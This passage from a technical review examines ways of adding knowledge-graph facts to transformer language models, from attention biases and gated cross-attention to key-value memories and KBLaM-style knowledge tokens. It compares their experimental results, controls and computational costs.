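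Duggal and colleagues tested a graph bias (Form A) and gated cross-attention to concepts (Form B). Their main model was flan-t5-small, with all 77 million weights frozen. They used 100 test questions each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, two benchmarks whose questions require facts from several passages. Both forms and the unmodified model received the same five retrieved passages for each question, so differences in retrieval couldn't affect the comparison.

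Their graph, unlike ConceptNet or Wikidata, was built from the benchmarks' passages. Software extracted names and noun phrases and linked those that occurred together or had similar embeddings. This produced over 20,000 concepts for each benchmark.

Form A adds a matrix B to the scores in two encoder layers:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)V

B_ij = μ_i μ_j (θ₁w_ab + θ₂e^(−γ·dist(a,b)))

Here a and b are the concepts linked to tokens i and j, and μ_i and μ_j are the linker's confidence in those links. The edge between a and b has strength w_ab, the shortest path between them has dist(a,b) edges, and γ sets how fast the effect fades with distance. Token pairs without concepts get a bias of 0. The full design also has terms for a concept's centrality and for time, but the experiments used only the two terms above, with θ₁ and θ₂ as the only trained weights.

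With Form A switched on, token pairs linked to "gold" concepts, those in the annotated supporting facts, received on average 2.758 times as much attention as pairs linked to distractors. With it off, the ratio was 2.759. The pretrained model already gave more attention to the gold pairs, partly because they are closer together in the text. Comparing only pairs at similar distances, and leaving out pairs within one concept, lowered the ratio to 2.03. Form A changed none of the 200 answers and made the system 16% slower.

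The bias was too small to change the attention weights much. It averaged 0.0020, while the attention scores had a standard deviation of 4.30, about 2,000 times as much. (The abstract gives the difference as four orders of magnitude, but these figures give a little over three.) Adding 0.002 to a score multiplies the corresponding weight, before normalisation, by e^0.002, or about 1.002. Form A also had little effect on the output. It typically shifted the scores of candidate output tokens by at most 0.006, while the two best candidates were typically at least 0.93 apart.

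The trained coefficients, 0.00999 and 0.00761, had hardly moved from their starting value of 0.01. Duggal and colleagues used a learning rate of only 10⁻⁵, so the small bias may partly reflect their training set-up. They therefore also multiplied the trained coefficients by factors of up to 10,000, without training again:

| Coefficients multiplied by | Mean bias | Answers changed (of 200) | F1 | Gold-to-distractor ratio |
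|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 0 | – | 0.188 | 2.759 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.188 | 2.758 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 2 | 0.188 | 2.748 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 9 | 0.190 | 2.648 |
| 1,000 | 1.957 | 122 | 0.157 | 2.257 |
| 10,000 | 19.57 | 136 | 0.111 | 2.445 |

Once the bias was comparable in size to the attention scores, it changed most of the answers and made them worse. It didn't make attention more selective at any scale, because the distractors were also well connected in the graph and received a similar boost.

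A revised Form A was designed to favour tokens whose concepts resembled the question or lay near the question's concepts in the graph. The strength of this bias started at 1 instead of 0.01. Training turned the strength negative, so the model paid slightly less attention to all concepts, with a mean bias of −0.176 for gold tokens and −0.174 for distractors. F1 rose to 0.197, but a control with shuffled relevance values reached the same score. Even the better of the two relevance measures ranked a gold token above a distractor only 62% of the time.

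A hard mask can work much better than a learned bias, at least in a network that learns to process graphs from the start. In *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026) put a small three-layer transformer on top of a pretrained text encoder and let it attend over the nodes of a film graph. On questions that require following three edges, it answered 12.9% correctly both without any graph structure and with a learned bias for each relation type. A mask that allowed attention only between neighbours raised this to 85.4%, and combining the mask with relation-specific weights raised it to 92.6%. With the mask, each layer carries information across one edge, so three layers cover three steps.

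This is hard to copy in a pretrained language model, whose layers rely on attention between words that no graph connects. K-BERT avoids the problem by keeping all attention between the original words and applying its mask only to attention that involves the inserted words.

### Concept-Grounded Attention: cross-attention to concepts

Form B lets the tokens attend to vectors for the retrieved concepts. With one concept per row of the matrix C, and learned matrices P_K and P_V, it computes

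K_c = CP_K and V_c = CP_V

U = softmax(QK_cᵀ/√d + log(r + ε))V_c

H′ = H + η ⊙ U

The queries Q come from the text, r contains a relevance value for each concept, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking log 0. Adding log r to a score multiplies the concept's weight by r before normalisation, so a concept with relevance 0.5 counts half as much as an equally good match with relevance 1. The gate η is a sigmoid with a separate value for each dimension. In the full design, r also depends on whether a concept was valid at the time in question and on how well sources confirm it, but the multi-step questions didn't involve these distinctions.

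The first version also applied a new layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, to the sum of H and the gated signal. F1 fell from 0.188 to 0.006. Duggal and colleagues traced the failure by testing the module before any training, when F1 was already 0.003 and 41 of the 200 answers were empty. Forcing the gate to zero made no difference, so the concepts could not be the cause.

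In flan-t5-small, each layer normalises a copy of its input and adds its output to the unnormalised sum in the residual stream. The extra normalisation acted on the sum itself and changed it by 97% of its length. If the direction stayed roughly the same, the hidden states shrank to about 3% of their usual size. The later layers still added outputs of normal size, which would have outweighed the earlier layers' contributions. Training on 60 examples didn't fix this.

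The repaired version leaves out the extra normalisation and starts the gate's bias at −4. Before training, it reproduced the original model's answers exactly. Duggal and colleagues then trained it on 500 questions. As a control, they trained and tested the same module with concepts, relevance values and gold labels from other questions. The table gives F1, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and training | Without Form B | Right concepts | Concepts from other questions |
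|---|---|---|---|
| flan-t5-small, one pass through the data | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| flan-t5-small, three passes | 0.188 | 0.221 | 0.213 |
| flan-t5-small, three passes, better relevance values | 0.188 | 0.221 | 0.211 |
| flan-t5-base, three passes, better relevance values | 0.276 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

After three passes, Form B with the right concepts was significantly better than no Form B (a gain of 0.033, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.062). This meets the first condition for transfer. The second depends on the comparison with mismatched concepts, where the difference was only 0.008 (interval from 0.000 to 0.020). The module probably learned something about the task that didn't depend on the concepts, such as the kind of answer the benchmarks require.

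The better relevance values came from a separate model that compared each sentence with the question. They raised the difference to 0.010, on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). This difference came from just eight questions, of which seven improved and one got worse. When Duggal and colleagues repeated the test with flan-t5-base, which has 250 million weights, the difference vanished. The right and wrong concepts led to the same answer for 198 of the 200 questions.

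The results would again have looked better if judged by attention weights. After one pass, Form B gave each gold concept 3.5 times as much attention as each distractor. The module with mismatched concepts showed the same preference for the concepts labelled gold in its borrowed sets, so the preference came from the concepts' features and relevance values, not from the question.

Gate values are also an unreliable measure of a module's effect. The trained gate stood at 0.53, about half open, yet Form B changed the hidden states at its layer by only 0.03%. In *The Gate Always Closes*, Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in a model that processes images and text. Their gate ended at 0.005, apparently shut, but the injected signal still lowered the score by 6.7 percentage points on questions about how objects in an image relate. The signal entered as separate tokens,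 so it was not added to a much larger hidden state, and the normalisation in the next layer scaled the tiny vectors back up. Farazi and colleagues recommend switching a module off and measuring what changes, which is also how Duggal and colleagues found the problem with Form A.

However, the graph in this test gave Form B little new information. It came from the benchmarks' own passages, so most of what a concept's short label could add was already in the text the model received. Retrieval also recovered only 1.5% of the gold paths (the correct chains of concepts) in full. When Duggal and colleagues wrote the retrieved paths out as text next to the passages, F1 was 0.178, compared with 0.188 without them, although the share of exactly correct answers rose from 13.0% to 13.5%. The paths and passages had to share a limit of 384 tokens. If the written-out paths didn't help either, Form B's failure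 is as much evidence against the graph as against cross-attention.

### How far results on such small models carry

With an F1 score of 0.188, flan-t5-small gets most of the questions wrong even when it is given passages. It may be too weak to use a helpful concept, and 200 questions are too few to detect a small benefit. The total gain from Form B shrank from 0.033 with flan-t5-small to 0.005 with flan-t5-base, which doesn't suggest that larger models benefit more. But flan-t5-base, with 250 million weights, is still tiny compared with current models.

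Duggal and colleagues also tested three models of 72 to 122 billion weights, but through a text-only interface, so they couldn't insert either form and instead put structured information in the prompt. Adding dates to the retrieved parts of long conversations raised these models' accuracy by 17 to 25 percentage points, compared with 13 points for a model of 780 million weights. In another test, which used invented news reports, labels showing whether independent sources had confirmed a claim reduced unsupported statements from 19–68% to at most 5%. However, the rule that produced the labels also defined the correct answers, so the labels themselves supplied part of the answer. The experiment with dates still shows that a larger model can benefit more from the same explicit information, and a null result for cross-attention at 77 million weights doesn't rule out a benefit at 100 billion.

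Farazi and colleagues provide some evidence from models of intermediate size, though it involves images instead of facts. They injected information about how regions of an image relate to one another into models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The gate ended near zero in all 15 runs with one model and all 3 with another. With a third model, removing the trained pathway when the model answered questions improved accuracy by up to 15 points. Farazi and colleagues don't expect gates to close in the same way when the injected signal depends on the text, as it does in Form B, where the queries come from the tokens.

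These differences may depend more on whether the added signal is redundant than on model size. In *Flamingo*, where the gates grew, the language model has no access to the image except through cross-attention. The models of Farazi and colleagues already processed the image from which the extra signal came, and flan-t5-small already had the passages from which its concepts came. Duggal and colleagues propose testing Form B with more training data and with concepts that carry information missing from the text.

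## Key-value memories that store facts

Duggal and colleagues computed the keys and values of their cross-attention from the same concept vectors. In a key-value memory, keys and values have different content. For the triple (Blade Runner, directed_by, Ridley Scott), the key can hold the film and the relation, and the value only the director. The question "Who directed Blade Runner?" contains the film and the relation, so it matches the key, and the memory returns Ridley Scott.

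Attention with one vector per triple is less direct because the same vector is both matched against the question and returned. It includes Ridley Scott's name, which doesn't help with matching, and the film's title, which the question already contains.

### The read operation

Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, introduced this design to answer questions about films. Their memory consists of slots, each with a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. For a query q, one read computes

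p_i = exp(q·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j)

o = Σ_i p_i v_i

If each slot uses one vector as both its key and its value, a key-value memory becomes an ordinary memory network, an older design that works like attention over whole triples.

The network represents questions, keys and values by adding up learned vectors for their words, which ignores word order. To save computation, it compares each question only with keys that share at least one of the question's words, not counting very common words. It also stores each triple a second time in reverse, with Ridley Scott in the key and Blade Runner as the value, because people also ask what Ridley Scott directed.

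Some questions need more than one fact. After a read, the network adds the result to the query and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix R₁:

q₂ = R₁(q + o)

The network then reads the memory again with q₂, and each further read has its own matrix. Suppose the question is who wrote the film that Ridley Scott directed. The first read can match the reversed triple and return Blade Runner. The new query contains Blade Runner, so it can match the key (Blade Runner, written_by) and return the writers. After the last read, the network compares the final query with a vector for each possible answer and picks the best match.

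Miller and colleagues tested this on WikiMovies, a set of about 100,000 film questions that they built. With a graph of film facts, the key-value memory answered 93.9% of the questions correctly. An ordinary memory network, which had the same triples but stored each one as a single vector, reached 78.5%, and a network without memory reached 54.4%. Separating keys from values therefore raised accuracy by about 15 points.

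They also turned the graph's triples into sentences with simple templates, such as "Blade Runner came out in 1982", and had the network read those instead. Accuracy fell to 82.9%, although the facts were the same. The network adds up word vectors, so it can hardly tell a subject from an object in a sentence. Pretrained transformers do this easily, so the result is probably not a reason to avoid giving them triples as text.

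### Mihaylov and Frank: a memory of ConceptNet facts

In *Knowledgeable Reader*, Mihaylov and Frank (2018) filled a key-value memory with everyday knowledge. They used the Children's Book Test, in which a system reads 20 sentences of a story and chooses which of ten words fills a gap in the next sentence. The missing words are common nouns in one part of the test and names in another.

Their system retrieves triples from the roughly 630,000 ConceptNet facts that come from Open Mind Common Sense. It gives each end of a triple 4 points if it matches a candidate answer, 3 if it matches the question and 2 if it matches the story. A triple that links a candidate to the question therefore gets 7 points, and one that links two words in the story gets 4. The system keeps the same number of top triples for each candidate, usually five, so that words with many entries in ConceptNet have no advantage.

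A recurrent network reads each triple from left to right and produces one vector for the subject, one for the relation and one for the object. In the main version, the subject's vector is the key and the object's vector is the value. Each word c of the story and the question reads the memory once, and the system mixes the result o with the word's own vector in a fixed proportion:

c′ = 0.5c + 0.5o

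The system compares the gap with each candidate four times, with and without knowledge on either side, and adds up the four scores using learned weights. In one trained network, the comparison without any knowledge had the largest weight, 2.13, and the others had weights between 1.41 and 1.84. These weights are the same for all questions and there is no gate, so the system can't turn off the memory for a question whose facts are useless.

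The table gives test accuracy with 50 facts per question.

| Where the knowledge enters | Common nouns | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.80 | 70.30 |
| Question only | 66.32 | 69.72 |
| Story only | 67.96 | 70.88 |
| Question and story | 66.32 | 69.68 |
| All four comparisons combined | 67.64 | 70.24 |

Every version with knowledge beats the one without on common nouns, but the combined version gives no improvement on names. Mihaylov and Frank report a gain on names, from 70.3 to 71.4, using a version with 100 facts and knowledge in the story only, which they picked because it did best on the validation set. It makes sense that everyday knowledge helps little with guessing which character a sentence is about.

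Mihaylov and Frank also tried using the object's vector as both key and value. Accuracy on common nouns fell from 67.64 to 67.48, or four questions out of 2,500. That difference is too small to show that a key-value memory is valuable, though they take it as evidence that it is. The contrast with the 15 points on WikiMovies may come from the way they encode triples. Their recurrent network processes the subject and the relation before the object, so the object's vector contains some information about both and can also serve as a key.

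In one of their examples, a read supplies the missing word "head" in a passage where a character brushes aside the feathers from a bird's "xxxxx" and kisses its closed eyes. The triple (eyes, PartOf, head) isn't among the retrieved facts, but (ear, PartOf, head) is. At the gap, the model puts most of its attention on that triple and reads out "head". In another example, where someone climbs up a cliff, the system answers correctly without knowledge, but the triple (inlet, PartOf, sea) changes the answer to "sea".

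Mihaylov and Frank didn't test the memory with facts from other questions, so it's unclear how much of the gain of about three points depends on having the right facts. Increasing the number of facts from 50 to 500 made little difference, and all scores stayed between 67.2 and 68.1. Some systems of the time that read the story several times and didn't use ConceptNet did better, and the best reached 71.9.

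### One key with several values

Many relations link a subject to more than one object. For the revolving-door question, a memory with the subject and relation as key has five slots with the same key, (revolving door, AtLocation), one for each option. Identical keys get identical scores. If that score is s, each slot gets the weight

e^s / (5e^s) = 0.2

and the read returns

o = 0.2(v_bank + v_library + v_store + v_mall + v_New York)

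This is true for every possible query. Mentioning security in the query changes s equally for all five slots. A second read has the same problem.

The average can even favour a wrong option. Suppose that all five value vectors have length 1 and that every pair has a dot product of 0, except "store" and "mall", whose dot product is 0.5. The dot product of o with "store" or "mall" is then 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, while for "bank" it is 0.2. The average is closest to the options that most resemble the others, regardless of the question.

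ConceptNet also places revolving doors in buildings, at the entrances to buildings and in fancy hotels, according to a database at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Adding these three values would reduce each weight to 0.125. Mihaylov and Frank use only the subject as the key, which makes the problem worse because all facts about revolving doors then share one key, whatever the relation.

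The triple (bank, RelatedTo, security) could break the tie. When it is stored in reverse, its key contains "security" and its value is "bank", so a question about a security measure can match it. But the key of (security, IsA, department) also contains "security", and its value is "department". If all seven slots get the same score, "bank" gets 2/7 of the weight, and "department" and "store" together also get 2/7.

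Extra context in the key would solve the problem. If the slot for "bank" had the key (revolving door, AtLocation, for security), it could score higher than the other four for a query that mentions security. ConceptNet doesn't record such conditions, so somebody would have to add them. Without such conditions, the slots differ only in their values, so extra context in the query helps only if the system compares the query with the values.

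The problem does less harm on WikiMovies. Any film Ridley Scott directed is a correct answer to the question of which films he directed, so an average of several right answers still helps to pick one. The problem does more harm in a multiple-choice question built from five objects of the same relation, because four of the five are wrong.

### *Facts as Experts*: a second query for the values

Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, compare a query with the values as well. They group all triples with the same subject and relation into one entry. The key a is a learned transformation of the subject's vector and the relation's vector, a = W[subject; relation], and the value is the set of up to 32 objects. After the system has chosen a key, a second query z scores the objects o_i in the set:

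α_i = exp(z·o_i) / Σ_j exp(z·o_j)

value = Σ_i α_i o_i

Both queries come from the same hidden states, but through different learned matrices, so z can contain information that the key does not. In the revolving-door example, if "bank" scored 2 and the other places scored 0, "bank" would get a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09.

This would select the right answer, but the triples would contribute little, because they only narrow the answer down to the five places the question already lists. The preference for "bank" would have to come from the vectors, since training on text may have linked banks with security. Current language models can supply the missing reason without any fact memory. In an example from *PaceReasoner* (2026), a model explains that a revolving door lets only one person through at a time, which stops people from following others into a secure area. None of the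 seven retrieved triples contains that reason.

The rest of the system is a transformer similar to BERT that fills in masked names in Wikipedia text. In "Charles Darwin was born in ___ in 1809", the hidden state at the gap should select the key (Charles Darwin, born_in) and retrieve "United Kingdom". The memory holds 1.54 million Wikidata triples, and the system reads it after the last layer. Unlike Mihaylov and Frank's system, it is trained directly to choose the correct key. A key counts as correct if the text mentions its subject and its value set contains the masked name.

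If no such key exists, the correct choice is a special "null" key. Its probability λ decides how much the prediction relies on the text alone:

q = λ·(vector from the text) + (1 − λ)·(vector from the memory)

This is an empty slot in the softmax, like Yang and Mitchell's sentinel, and it also acts as a gate.

The system answered 63.3% of the trivia questions in FreebaseQA correctly, compared with 53.4% for the same transformer with a memory for entities but none for facts. However, the developers trained the transformer and its memory together, for 500,000 steps on Wikipedia, so the result provides little evidence about adding a memory to an already pretrained model.

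### Editing the memory without retraining

Because each entry stands for a known fact, people can add or replace entries without changing the weights. To test this, Verga and colleagues first kept the model from learning the answers during training. For every question, they removed all Wikipedia passages and stored facts in which the question's entity occurred together with the answer. They also removed training questions that shared an answer with a test question. After training, they added the missing facts to the memory.

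| System | FreebaseQA | WebQuestionsSP |
|---|---|---|
| No fact memory, evidence removed | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| Fact memory, evidence removed | 38.7 | 32.3 |
| Fact memory, facts added after training | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Fact memory, evidence never removed | 56.5 | 40.7 |

Adding the facts raised accuracy by 9.3 points on FreebaseQA and 6.9 on WebQuestionsSP, another set of factual questions. The weights did not change, so the gains must come from the facts. This is good evidence for the second condition of transfer. But the system with a fact memory was already 10.1 points ahead on FreebaseQA when the relevant facts were missing. Related facts or the additional training may explain that part of its advantage.

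Replacing a fact is harder than adding one, because the model has also learned the old fact from text. Verga and colleagues replaced the answer to every FreebaseQA test question with a plausible alternative and edited the memory to match. The model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions.

The conference version, *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2021), reports a revised test. When the researchers replaced each old fact with the new one, the model gave the new answer to 54.5% of the questions. When they also deleted every other fact about the entity in the question or the old answer, this rose to 70.3%. They explain that the remaining facts can still support other answers because a question may name several entities or a relation may have several objects. Few people would want to edit facts this way, though, since it deletes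 many true facts to add one.

### A relational memory for predicting text

These tests all use questions. *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (Liu, Yogatama and Blunsom, 2022) instead tests whether stored facts help a language model predict the next word. Its model, RelationLM, adds a memory for several hundred triples to a transformer with 122 million weights. As the model goes through an article, the system picks out the five most characteristic names in the latest stretch of text and adds triples about them to the memory. Once the memory is full, new triples replace the oldest ones.

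Each triple has only one vector, which serves as both key and value. The relational memory is therefore gated attention over whole triples, despite its name. The gate mixes the attention output with the hidden state after the last layer.

Software extracted most of the triples, such as (Joe Biden, was nominated, vice president), from the model's own training text rather than from an existing knowledge graph. Perplexity on the test set fell from 19.9 to 19.2 for Wikipedia articles and from 21.5 to 20.7 for news. The table shows results on the Wikipedia validation set with other memory contents.

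| Contents of the memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19.0 |
| Subjects only | 19.0 |
| Subjects and objects | 18.7 |
| Full triples | 18.5 |
| Full triples about randomly chosen names from the text | 19.1 |
| Full triples from Freebase | 19.0 |

The benefit disappears when the memory holds only the subjects, or triples about randomly chosen names, so the added weights can't explain the benefit and the memory meets the second condition. But facts from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, didn't help at all. The researchers suspect that these facts, many of them birthplaces, occupations and religions, are too general for most texts. The triples that helped came from text the model had trained on anyway, so the memory worked more as a reminder than as a source of new knowledge.

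For news, much of the benefit came from recent text, because the system can extract triples from the part of the test set it has already processed. Validation perplexity fell from 21.7 to 21.0 with these triples, but only to 21.4 without them.

With the memory, perplexity in the news test fell by 5.1% on names and 0.7% on other words. In the Wikipedia test, it fell by 2.7% on names and 2.9% on other words. The researchers conclude that the memory mainly helps to predict names, but only the news test supports this.

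Editing a triple can also change RelationLM's output. Given the triple (Obama, born in, Hawaii), the model continued "Obama was born in" with Hawaii. When the researchers replaced Hawaii in the triple with Kenya or Paris, the continuation changed too. They give only this example and no success rate.

A memory of plain text worked at least as well. SPALM, which stores stretches of text with the word that followed each, reached a perplexity of 19.0 on the Wikipedia test set, against 19.2 for RelationLM, and combining the two gave 18.6. In question answering, which approach does better depends on whether the graph contains the answer. The model in Verga and colleagues' 2021 paper answered 54.7% of WebQuestionsSP questions correctly, against 50.1% for RAG, which retrieves Wikipedia passages. On TriviaQA, whose questions come from quiz websites, it reached only 29.1%, while three systems that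 retrieve passages scored between 56.8% and 67.6%. Retrieving text and putting it in the model's input has since largely replaced these fact memories, although KBLaM and its successors have again put stored keys and values inside large language models.

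## Facts as extra keys and values in large language models

Verga and colleagues trained their fact memory together with the transformer. *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a fact memory to an already trained model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It puts facts inside the attention layers alongside the prompt's tokens, so that a token can attend to a fact as it would to another token.

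### From a triple to a key and a value in every layer

Take the triple (Blade Runner, director, Ridley Scott). KBLaM writes the subject and relation as "The director of Blade Runner" and the object as "Ridley Scott". A sentence encoder, which is a pretrained model that turns a piece of text into a single vector, converts the two strings into vectors k and v with 1,536 numbers each. For every attention layer, two learned matrices then resize them to the length D of the model's own keys and values:

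k̃ = W̃_K k and ṽ = W̃_V v

Wang and colleagues call this pair a knowledge token because it takes up the same space as the stored key and value of one ordinary token, however long the object is.

In each layer, token n of the text computes its usual query q_n and a second query q̃_n for the facts. The matrix for the second query starts as a copy of the pretrained one. With M facts, the output for token n is

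y_n = (Σ_m exp(s̃_m) ṽ_m + Σ_i exp(s_i) v_i) / (Σ_m exp(s̃_m) + Σ_i exp(s_i))

where s̃_m = q̃_n·k̃_m/√D is the score of fact m and s_i = q_n·k_i/√D is the score of text token i, for all tokens up to n. Without any facts, the formula reduces to the attention of the original model.

Facts have keys and values but no queries, so they don't attend to one another or to the text. With M facts and N text tokens, the table of scores has N rows and M + N columns, so Wang and colleagues call this rectangular attention. The order of the facts makes no difference, and changing a fact means replacing one knowledge token. When facts are written out in a prompt, by contrast, the hidden states of each fact depend on the facts before it, so an edit affects everything that follows. As in older key-value memories, facts with the same subject and relation share a key and always get equal weights.

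A single softmax covers facts and text, so a token doesn't have to spend its attention on irrelevant facts. The text plays the part of the empty slot in Yang and Mitchell's network, and the facts' total share of the attention acts as a gate:

λ = Σ_m exp(s̃_m) / (Σ_m exp(s̃_m) + Σ_i exp(s_i))

The value of this gate depends on the number of facts. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens with a score of 1 each, and the memory holds 100 irrelevant facts with a score of 0 each. The facts then get 42% of the attention. With 10,000 irrelevant facts, they would get 99%, leaving about 1% for the prompt.

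To prevent this, Wang and colleagues multiply each fact's exponential by 100/M when the model answers questions, where 100 is the largest number of facts in any training example. In the example above, this brings the share back to 42%. But this scaling doesn't make the relevant fact easier to find. A relevant fact with a score of 6 would get 63% of the attention among 100 facts, but only 1.7% among 10,000.

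### What KBLaM can and cannot do

Llama 3 and the sentence encoder stay frozen. In each layer, training changes only the second query matrix and the two matrices for the facts. With 32 layers and D = 4,096, the formulas imply about 940 million trained weights, more than a tenth of the model's size. Training took one to two days on a single GPU.

GPT invented the training facts, producing 45,000 names and giving each a description, a purpose and a set of objectives, for about 135,000 triples in all. Wang and colleagues instructed it to keep the details unrelated to the names, so Tempura Titan is a bodybuilder and Samosa Sage is a philosopher. Each training example combines 10 to 100 triples with a question about one, several or none of them.

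This design satisfies the second condition for transfer. Nobody can guess what Samosa Sage does, so a correct answer has to come from the supplied triple, whatever else the 940 million weights have learned. Without the triples, Llama 3 gave no sensible answers.

Wang and colleagues tested KBLaM on invented triples held out of training and on triples extracted from the emails of the energy company Enron. They compared it with the unmodified Llama 3, given all the triples as text in the prompt. On the invented triples, the two models' answers were about equally good. On the Enron triples, KBLaM's answers were worse than Llama 3's answers from the prompt, but still better than answers given without any triples.

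Attention in layer 15 also shows which fact the model is using. On the invented facts, the five triples with the most attention included the right one about as often as the top five results from BM25, a standard keyword search. On Enron, KBLaM fell further behind BM25 as the number of triples grew. When GPT-4 had altered the names in the questions, for instance from "Euler's Edifice" to "Euler's Building", KBLaM did better than BM25 however many triples there were, because keyword search depends on exact words.

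KBLaM can also refuse to answer. In a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, it refused a constant share of the unanswerable questions as the number of triples grew, but it refused more and more of the answerable ones. Refusals of answerable questions increased even faster for Llama 3 with the facts in its prompt.

Part of this behaviour doesn't depend on what the facts contain. In the early layers, the keys and values of different triples are nearly identical, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these vectors act as a general instruction to use the memory. When the researchers added the facts only in every tenth layer, KBLaM stopped refusing altogether.

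Wang and colleagues report that quality drops on facts unlike those in training, and that they did not train the model to combine several facts in a chain of reasoning. Compressing an object into one vector can also lose its exact wording. This does little harm to a description such as "a smart lighting system with customizable settings", but they warn that it is a problem for exact names and numbers. Most objects in a graph like Wikidata are names or numbers of this kind, such as "Ridley Scott".

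The comparison with text stops at 200 triples because the GPU ran out of memory. That limit is due more to the software than to the use of text, since 200 short triples come to a few thousand tokens, and widely used implementations of attention handle inputs of that length without storing the full table of scores. The more practical alternative is to search for the five best triples and put only those in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that KBLaM generated text faster than this method, but they compared the two only on speed and memory, not on the quality of the answers.

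### The cost of a million facts

In each layer, every text token needs a dot product with M + N keys, and each dot product takes D multiplications. Computing the weighted sum of the M + N values takes as many multiplications as the dot products. For N tokens, the total is about 2(M + N)·N·D multiplications, or O((M + N)·N·D), which grows linearly with the number of facts, M.

When facts are written as text, their tokens have queries as well as keys and values. If each of the M facts is T tokens long, all MT + N input tokens attend to one another, which takes O((MT + N)²·D) operations. Storing the facts' keys and values and reusing them for later questions avoids most of this computation, but the store then contains MT keys instead of M, and editing a fact requires recomputing everything after it.

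With a million facts and a thousand text tokens, KBLaM computes about a billion dot products in each layer, a thousand times as many as the model would need without facts. If the facts were supplied as text instead, at ten tokens each, the model would need about 100 trillion per layer the first time it processed them.

Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *AtlasKV*, reduce the term for the facts to a multiple of the cube root of M. They group the keys of similar facts into clusters and group those clusters again, which gives a tree with three levels. Each group has about S = ∛M members, and its key is a summary of theirs. For a million facts, S is 100, so the tree has 100 keys at the top, 10,000 in the middle and a million at the bottom. The search then takes three steps:

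- It compares the token's query with the S keys at the top and keeps the best 128.
- It compares the query with the members of those groups, at most 128·S keys, and keeps the best 64.
- It compares the query with the members of those 64 clusters, which are individual facts, and keeps the best 16 for attention.

That adds up to at most S + 128S + 64S = 193·∛M comparisons for each token. With a million facts, the top level has fewer than 128 keys, so the first step discards nothing. The total is 100 + 10,000 + 6,400 = 16,500 comparisons, plus 1,000 for the text. KBLaM needs 1,001,000, about 57 times as many. Using the cube root without the constant of 193 would overstate the saving as about 900 times. For a billion facts, the maximum is 193,000 comparisons.

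Discarding facts before the softmax also reduces dilution. In the earlier example, if the three steps kept the relevant fact, which has a score of 6, and only 15 irrelevant ones, the relevant fact would get 73% of the attention.

AtlasKV needs less than 20 GB of GPU memory with a billion triples, whereas KBLaM needs over 40 GB with only 100,000. The 20 GB don't include the keys and values that AtlasKV isn't currently using, which it keeps in the computer's main memory. Even the sentence encoder's short vectors, with 384 numbers each, would take up about 1.5 terabytes for a billion triples.

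Huang and colleagues measured accuracy only up to 10,000 triples. The table shows how often the right fact received the most attention in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. ATLAS-CC is a graph that software extracted from web pages.

| Test facts | Number of triples | KBLaM | AtlasKV without the tree | AtlasKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 100 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 67.3 |
| Enron | 1,000 | 29.1 | 56.4 | 41.8 |
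| Enron | 10,000 | 9.1 | 27.3 | 21.8 |
| ATLAS-CC | 100 | 21.8 | 96.4 | 89.1 |
| ATLAS-CC | 1,000 | 12.7 | 83.6 | 61.8 |
| ATLAS-CC | 10,000 | 3.6 | 61.8 | 40.0 |

Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/55, so each is probably based on only 55 questions. The differences on ATLAS-CC are still far too large to be due to chance. The tree is more efficient, but it lowers accuracy there by up to 22 points.

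Without the tree, AtlasKV's attention is mathematically the same as KBLaM's, so its advantage comes from the training data. KBLaM's invented facts have only three relations: description, purpose and objectives. Huang and colleagues took AtlasKV's training facts from a large graph and had a language model rewrite each relation as a noun, which produces keys such as "the cause of John founded StockLemon.com". Training on more varied objects also improves accuracy. On a 10,000-triple graph of scientific papers, accuracy fell from 47.3% to 9.1% when they trained only on named entities, without events.

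These scores for KBLaM are lower than those its developers reported, partly because Huang and colleagues used a smaller sentence encoder. They also had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 1. Answers based on facts written as text scored above 0.9, better than AtlasKV's, but in their set-up the GPU's 48 GB of memory could not handle more than 100 triples this way.

### Training attention to find the right fact

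KBLaM and AtlasKV learn to attend to the right fact only indirectly, because doing so makes the correct answer more likely. *SR-KI* (Yu, Huang and Liu, 2025) keeps this indirect training but also trains attention directly. It adds facts from Wikidata to the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using the same keys, values and rectangular attention as KBLaM.

They first train the added matrices as in KBLaM. Then they look for the layer where the right facts matter most by supplying the correct facts to one layer at a time and random facts to all the others. The model gives the most correct answers when layer 25 receives the correct facts.

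In the second stage of training, they average the attention that each fact receives from all text tokens in layer 25. Writing a_i for this average, the additional loss for a correct fact j is

L_a = −log( exp(a_j/τ) / Σ_i exp(a_i/τ) )

The sum includes the correct fact and the wrong facts that currently receive the most attention. The loss is small only if the correct fact receives clearly more attention than each of these wrong facts. Because the averages differ little, Yu and colleagues divide them by τ = 0.05, which makes the differences 20 times as large. Verga and colleagues had also trained their memory to select the correct key, but in a single lookup after the last layer.

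When answering a question, each layer before layer 25 selects its own 100 best facts, and all later layers reuse the 100 that layer 25 selects. With 10,000 triples, this reuse raised accuracy from 50% to 78% on the task described next. The first 25 layers must still compare the text with every fact, so the amount of computation still grows in proportion to M.

Each fact in the tests was labelled with a random letter, which was stored as a separate triple. The model had to give both the fact's object and its letter. The table shows, in per cent, how often the model gave the right letter and what share of the required triples were among the ten that received the most attention in layer 25.

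| Number of triples | Right letter, KBLaM | Right letter, SR-KI | In top ten, KBLaM | In top ten, SR-KI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 47.2 | 99.7 |
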